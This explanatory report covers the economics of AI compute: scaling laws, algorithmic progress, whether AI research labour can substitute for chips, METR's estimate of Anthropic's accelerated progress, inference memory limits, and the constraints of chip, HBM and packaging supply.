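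In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on size and data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate the work. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that engineers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained to test its conclusions:

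$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports fitted values of $A \approx 406.4$, $B \approx 410.7$, $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$. The fitted value of $E$ was about 1.69.

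For the standard example, with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.058 + 0.077 \approx 1.83$$

With ten times the compute, a developer could increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 632 billion and 63 trillion. The loss would then be

$$1.69 + 0.040 + 0.056 \approx 1.79$$

The total loss falls by only about 2%, but the part above $E$, the only part that training can reduce, falls by 30%. That means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 16.1% to 16.8%, where the maximum is 18.5%. Another tenfold increase would reduce the loss by about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the first.

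The 30% figure is fairly robust because it depends mainly on the exponents. The reduction would be 28% if both exponents were 0.28 and 32% if both were 0.34. The value of $E$ is less certain and varies with the text.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the best division by substituting $D = C/6N$, where $C$ is the total training FLOP, and solving for the $N$ with the lowest loss. The best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, which is the basis for a popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

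The published constants don't match the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They give an optimum of about 93 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute and 133 for the standard example's. The constants are accurate enough to estimate the effect of ten times more compute, but not to set the exact ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers also exceed 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

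### From loss to capability

A 2% lower loss could mean a slightly better chatbot or one that can complete a proof for the first time. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their conclusions on language tasks because loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes.

Benchmark scores track compute more directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale and relates their position to the logarithm of their training compute. Under this relationship, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, even though it reduces the loss by less each time. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay from the think tank IAPS, presents Epoch AI data in which scores on reasoning benchmarks rise with training compute across several orders of magnitude. But models trained with more compute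 are usually also newer, with better data and methods, so these comparisons overstate the effect of compute alone.

There is similar evidence for reinforcement learning. IAPS shows that OpenAI's reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, scored higher on competition mathematics as their training compute increased.

More compute at inference also helps, and its effect is easier to isolate because the model stays the same. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and reported its results on a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. When a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts, the model solved 93%, so a thousand times the compute eliminated about three-quarters of the errors.

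Overall progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast on three measures, but finds no acceleration on a fourth. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute at inference at about the same time, so their contributions can't be separated using this data.

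### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. The largest run it lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020, so compute grew roughly 1,600-fold in five years, or 4.2 times a year. If it had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. No run of that size is publicly known, but one may exist, because developers rarely publish such figures.

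Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Together, these trends would increase compute by a factor of 5.2 a year, which is close to the observed growth.

Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and may reach nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Once training time stops growing, developers would need even more chips to keep increasing the computing power of their largest runs at the same pace. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so if both trends continued, the largest run's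 share of the world's new chips would have to double each year.

### Better algorithms

The main objection to this view is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, the gain is tenfold, as if the developer had ten times as many chips.

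An influential early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared hundreds of language models and found that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 times a year. It estimates that one change, dividing compute between parameters and data according to the Chinchilla formula, reduced the compute needed by a factor of between 1.75 and 4. The compute actually used for training grew by a factor of around 10 million over roughly the same period.

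Newer estimates are higher but extremely uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that software (both algorithms and data) becomes ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect equals a 50-fold annual increase in compute, and chips contribute 41% of that on a logarithmic scale. Across the 80% interval, the chips' share would range from 29% to 70%.

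One reason for the uncertainty is that these studies infer progress from finished models. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

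#### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM (an earlier type of network) to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

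They then trained both designs at several sizes. To reach a relatively high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Replacing the other components didn't change how performance improved with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed 352-fold and the Chinchilla division 3.7-fold, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, they estimated that all known innovations combined gave a gain of less than 100-fold.

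If this is right, developers still need chips even as algorithms improve, because the largest efficiency gains go to those who already have many. Over a decade, a university that trained small models would have become perhaps a hundred times more efficient, while the largest companies would have become thousands of times more efficient. Some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries would also come from applying two old ones with ever more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them.

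The evidence for these conclusions is limited. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so their result for 2023 is an extrapolation across about six orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress in software. Better data could save a lot of compute at any scale. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the most recent year it considered even though training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that depend on scale.

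### The case against scaling

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a good guide to capability. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) asks whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) summarises her argument that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training. A company that buys ten times as many chips therefore can't know which new abilities it will get. On this view, much of the money spent on large models buys a lead that is soon lost to better methods.

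These examples compare parameter counts, but a small model can still use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Falcon on 3.5 trillion and BLOOM on 366 billion. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B, 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon and 3.9 × 10^23 for BLOOM. Llama-3 8B therefore beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, although it has only about 1/22 as many parameters, and it used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM.

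A fivefold reduction in compute within a year is still large, and it supports Hooker's claim that a fixed compute threshold soon loses its meaning. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because a company can apply the better method to a larger model. Meta did this with Llama 3 405B, which used about 50 times as much compute as the 8B model. IAPS makes the same point about DeepSeek-V3, which matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. If less compute were an advantage, IAPS argues, companies would be selling their chips. Their behaviour is good evidence of what they expect from compute, but they could be wrong, and they also need chips to serve customers.

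Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. The Chinchilla formula can predict the loss of a model ten times as large as the standard example to within a few hundredths, but no comparable formula predicts whether that model can run a software project on its own.

### Compute for experiments

Developers also need chips to find better methods. To test a new training method, a researcher has to train models with and without it and compare them. A hundred tests that each use 1% of the final training run's compute take as much compute as the final run. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, not to the final training of released models.

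If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, small experiments can also be misleading. In their small tests, the Transformer had only a modest advantage over the LSTM. A laboratory that could run only such tests might have rejected the Transformer. It might also adopt a technique that stops helping in larger models.

Developers with fewer chips therefore find it harder to develop the algorithms that would reduce the number they need. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Developers with less compute can still copy published methods or learn from a rival's model, which takes far fewer experiments than discovering a method.

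### Can research labour replace compute?

AI systems now write much of the leading developers' code, so the supply of research labour is growing quickly. Whether that labour can make up for a shortage of chips is the main dispute about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes one camp that expects this feedback loop to compress several years of progress into one. The other camp expects it to stall because new algorithms get harder to find or because experiments need more compute than anyone can supply quickly.

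Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a simple model:

$$\text{speed of progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour here means serial labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI being as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. In the formula, doubling labour with the same compute makes progress 46% faster. To double the speed of progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

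The formula assumes that each input can partly replace the other. Economists measure how easily it can do so by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 1 in Greenblatt's model. The general version, with $R$ for labour and $C$ for compute relative to today, is

$$\text{speed} = \left[0.55\,R^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased while compute stayed the same.

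| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's model) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1.5 | 4.8 | 318 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of labour could speed up progress on today's chips by more than a factor of 2.2. If it is 2, a large enough supply of AI researchers could speed up progress with very few extra chips. But when labour only doubles, the rate of progress differs by less than 10% between the three cases, so it is hard to tell which is right using data from the period in which AI has made researchers two or three times as productive.

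Direct estimates don't settle it either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the leading models, the estimate fell to around zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all. Gundlach and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether experiments have to grow in this way, and only larger experiments can answer it.

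### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence on a real company comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers.

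Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

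Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

#### Who gets the credit?

Karthik Tadepalli objects that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Suppose AI doubles research labour and Anthropic doubles its research compute to match. In Greenblatt's model, progress then speeds up by

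$$2^{0.55} \times 2^{0.45} \approx 1.46 \times 1.37 = 2$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%, whatever the size of the increase. METR attributes 80% of the total acceleration to AI. If that 80% is split in the same way, AI labour accounts for 44% of the total and compute for 36%. The other 20% has other causes.

The result depends on the assumption that compute rises in step with labour. In the model, the value of an extra unit of compute depends on the ratio of labour to compute. When labour doubles, that value rises by 46%, and it returns to its old level only when compute has doubled too. A company that can buy any amount of compute at a constant price, and values each gain in progress equally, will therefore double its compute. If each extra unit costs more than the last, the company will stop sooner. For example, if the cost of an extra unit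 rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, the company would add only about 23%, and AI would account for roughly 80% of what it and the added compute contribute together.

Tadepalli concedes that a constant price is probably unrealistic, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. But the same summary quotes an Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as one would expect if faster coding had increased the demand for experiments.

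Anthropic's spending shows that it has obtained many more chips. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That includes compute for customers, and spending was already growing quickly before October 2025, when progress was slower. If new ideas get harder to find, some of that growth was needed just to keep progress steady. To explain an acceleration, research compute would have to have grown faster than its earlier trend, and total spending doesn't show whether it did.

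Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all share his view, made a separate estimate of labour. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, total output per researcher would rise by $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8-fold. In Greenblatt's model, that makes progress 1.8 times as fast with no additional compute, and 2.8 times as fast if compute keeps pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is much closer to the lower figure, but its interval reaches the higher one. The eightfold increase may overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose or code that nobody needs. Kwa's own central estimate of the gain from coding tools is 2.5-fold.

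Part of the disagreement is about how much of the effect to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, METR can reasonably credit AI with all of it. For someone deciding whether to restrict chips, the more useful comparison is with a company that has the same AI tools but can't get more compute. In the doubling example, that company's progress would be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, a loss of about half the acceleration. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how it allocates its compute. Figures for its research compute before and after October 2025 would show how much of this loss is hypothetical.

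## Why does running a model for its users take so many chips?

Training a model takes weeks or months, but the developer has to run it for as long as people use it. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ FLOP, and inference takes $2N$ FLOP per token, so inference has used as much arithmetic as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the standard example (200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens), that is 60 trillion tokens. A service that generated 10,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users would reach that total in six days.

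Inference also uses chips less efficiently than training does, because writing text depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, as in training, because the whole prompt is available from the start. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and every token requires another pass through the model.

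Suppose the standard example runs in 8-bit form, which takes up 200 gigabytes, on a server with eight H100s. Together the chips have 640 gigabytes of HBM, a memory bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 15.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.2 seconds at peak speed. To write a single token, the chips have to fetch all 200 gigabytes of parameters from HBM, so the most they can write for one user is

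$$\frac{26.8\ \text{terabytes per second}}{0.2\ \text{terabytes per token}} = 134\ \text{tokens per second}$$

Generating a 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 7.5 seconds, 37 times as long as processing the prompt, although it needs only an eighth of the arithmetic. During generation, the chips use 0.3% of their arithmetic capacity, as the roofline rule predicts.

Spreading the model over more chips adds bandwidth, but the chips then spend more time exchanging results. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone would limit the speed to 200 tokens per second if each step produced one token.

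### Sharing the cost among users

A server can generate text for many users at once through batching, which means fetching each parameter once and using it for every user's next token. The number of users it can batch depends mainly on how much text it has to store for each of them.

In every layer, attention uses two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The chips store these vectors in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recalculating them for each new token. If the standard example has 100 layers and, like Llama 3 405B, stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, the cache takes up about 205 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number. A user with 10,000 tokens of context (the prompt plus the answer so far) needs about 2 gigabytes. The parameters leave 440 gigabytes free, which is enough for 214 such users.

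The chips must also read each user's cache to write that user's next token, so

$$\text{tokens per second for each user} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of parameters} + \text{users} \times \text{cache per user}}$$

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 89 | 4,430 |
| 214 | 42 | 8,990 |

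When a server handles 214 users at once, each gets about a third of the speed that a single user would get alone, but the server generates 68 times as much text in total. If every user had 100,000 tokens of context, only 21 users would fit in the server's memory, and its total output would fall to about 890 tokens per second.

The service with a billion users has to generate 116 million tokens per second on average. If each server generates 8,990 tokens per second, the service needs about 103,000 H100s all year. That is over four times as many as would train the model in a month. Demand also rises and falls during the day. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

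Real servers fall short of these speeds. In Emberson and Sevilla's fit, chips achieve only about 30% of their peak bandwidth, partly because that figure includes the time chips spend communicating with each other. At that rate, the service would need about 340,000 H100s.

Speculative decoding can recover part of this loss. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt, so each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed but multiplies total output by only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up reading prompts.

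Long prompts can make arithmetic the limit again. Servers often read new prompts with arithmetic capacity that writing answers leaves idle, but that capacity is limited. Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writing an answer of 1,000 takes 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP, so the eight H100s could complete at most 4.4 such requests per second. That is about 4,400 tokens of output per second, half of what their memory would allow.

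Sparse models reduce arithmetic more than memory traffic. Kimi K2.6, the open model that Emberson and Sevilla used, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. However, different tokens need different experts (groups of parameters), so with more than about 100 users the chips fetch nearly all the experts from memory.

### Hardware for inference

Chips designed for inference have more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, like Google's TPU 8i, or keep more data in fast memory on the processor itself, like Amazon's Trainium3SR. Larger scale-up groups also help. An NVL72 rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of HBM and needs only one copy of the parameters, so it could hold the contexts of about 6,400 users with 10,000 tokens each, compared with about 1,900 for nine eight-chip H100 servers.

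FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of a chip's value for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### Reasoning models and agents

If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of working to reach a 500-token answer, it generates 21 times as many output tokens as it would for the answer alone.

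Agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, need long contexts as well. At each step, the agent adds its latest action and the tool's result to the context and runs the model again. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final context is 100,000 tokens long, but a server that reread everything at every step would process 2.55 million tokens. Keeping the KV cache between steps avoids the rereading, but then about 20 gigabytes of cache must be stored while the agent waits for its tools. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations put pressure on HBM capacity, so operators have to move some of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

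Usage data are consistent with this. An average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, while agentic coding requests average about 25,000 of input. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Emberson and Sevilla convert this to around a million output tokens per employee per day, equal to the output for 100 users of the billion-user service.

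### How much goes to customers?

Some developers still use less of their compute to serve customers than to do research. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports from the same securities filing that most of the compute spending went to research and development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion, or about 18% of revenue.

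The share was higher in 2025, when Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research compute, by Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

These shares understate how much inference the chips do, because developers count the text generation in reinforcement learning as research. This generation occupied about 80% of Beam's GPUs at that stage, and it runs into the same memory limits as serving users.

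### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

The table gives the explorer's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
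| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all of those chips were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, the total was about 12 million and their share was 51%. Epoch AI, using slightly earlier estimates, judges that the five developers probably had less than half.

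The rest of the chips run smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought recommender systems used about half of Meta's AI compute.

It is also debatable which chips count as a developer's own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their clouds, and the developer may not be able to move the chips that serve them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Including these chips would raise each developer's total by roughly 25%.

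The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses a faster forecast with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

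### Is demand outgrowing capacity?

Emberson and Sevilla tried to find out whether the world has enough chips to serve its users. They assumed that all 3.4 million of the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold for its GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. For each phase of inference, the researchers calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the results to match the benchmark runs. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the chips could write

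- 20 billion tokens per second if prompts have 8,000 tokens
- 6 billion if prompts have 25,000 tokens
- 500 million if prompts have 128,000 tokens.

Demand is harder to measure. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, according to one outside estimate, which probably includes prompts. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, the providers generate about 560 million tokens per second, less than 3% of the capacity for short prompts. But token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, demand would reach capacity in a little over three years.

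Emberson and Sevilla also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as Meta's employees do or as some of Apple's engineers may. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is based on every engineer spending $300 a day, Apple's reported limit per engineer. It is eight times the capacity for the longest prompts, while the lower figure is 1% of the capacity for short prompts.

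The study concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. This conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce today's tokens are, and a model larger than Kimi K2.6 would need more chips for the same number of tokens. More chips would also be needed if half of them were used for research. On the other hand, the study leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute, and newer data suggest faster growth in supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing speed, which grew 2.6-fold.

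Companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas during peak hours and rewarded use at other times. The interviewer in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* mentions developers who see usage limits and blocks on third-party tools as signs of a compute shortage. Usage limits alone prove little, since a company selling flat-rate subscriptions has to restrain its heaviest users even when it has plenty of chips. But the price of renting a GPU for an hour also rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

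### Will cheaper tokens close the gap?

The argument against a lasting chip shortage is that answers of the same quality keep getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no earlier transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and its output tokens cost 7.5 times less than those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A user satisfied with last year's quality can therefore use far fewer chips.

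So far, people have responded to lower prices by using more. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, while prices have fallen almost as fast. The title refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. If prices roughly follow the chip time that each token takes, Google's increase may have required only a modest number of extra chips. Axios reports that across the industry, usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

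Anthropic's accounts also support the counter-case that sales can grow rapidly without equally rapid growth in spending on chips for customers. Compared with its 2025 rate, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about seven times as high, while its spending on serving customers was at most 2.2 times as high. More efficient inference, higher prices or a different way of counting costs could explain the difference.

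Smaller models would help most with work that doesn't need the best model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or one to six for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. On cheap models, the same memory could run up to nearly 2 billion.

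## Why can the supply of AI chips not be raised quickly?

An advanced chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, which other companies design. A factory it started in December 2026 would reach full output in late 2029 at the earliest. Memory and packaging, which AI chips also need, have their own delays.

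### From design to server

Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU but has no factory to make it in. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that designers need two to three years to make full use of a new manufacturing process, and then one to two more to ramp up production. Large customers reserve factory capacity two to three years ahead, and some pay in advance, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). TSMC already has more designs to manufacture than it has capacity for, so the slow pace of design isn't the present limit.

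TSMC then makes Rubin's two processor dies on silicon wafers, which spend several months in the factory, using its 3-nanometre process. The name refers to a generation of technology, not a measured size. For the finest layers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb the light, and other machines etch the pattern into the silicon. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst noted that ASML had just announced an increase in its EUV capacity, but for 2028.

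New factories are also expensive. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. Wei expected this to pay for four or more plants, or up to $25 billion each. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre capacity was still short in the third quarter of 2026.

Rubin's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. They make dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, etch vertical channels through them, fill the channels with copper, grind the dies thinner and stack 8 or 12 of them. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip. All three makers had sold their whole output through 2026, and Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50% during 2026, but it has only about a fifth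 of the market, so this would add about 10% to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron are building factories that won't reach mass production until at least 2027.

Packaging joins the processor to the memory. An ordinary circuit board can't carry the thousands of fine connections that each HBM stack needs, so TSMC mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base with much finer wiring, a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Almost every leading AI chip uses CoWoS, so the AI industry suddenly came to depend on a small part of TSMC's business. Advanced packaging brought in only about 8% of the company's revenue in 2024.

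The packages are also getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 858 square millimetres at once. TSMC now makes some packages with five times that area and is developing others with 14 times, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the first size or five of the second.

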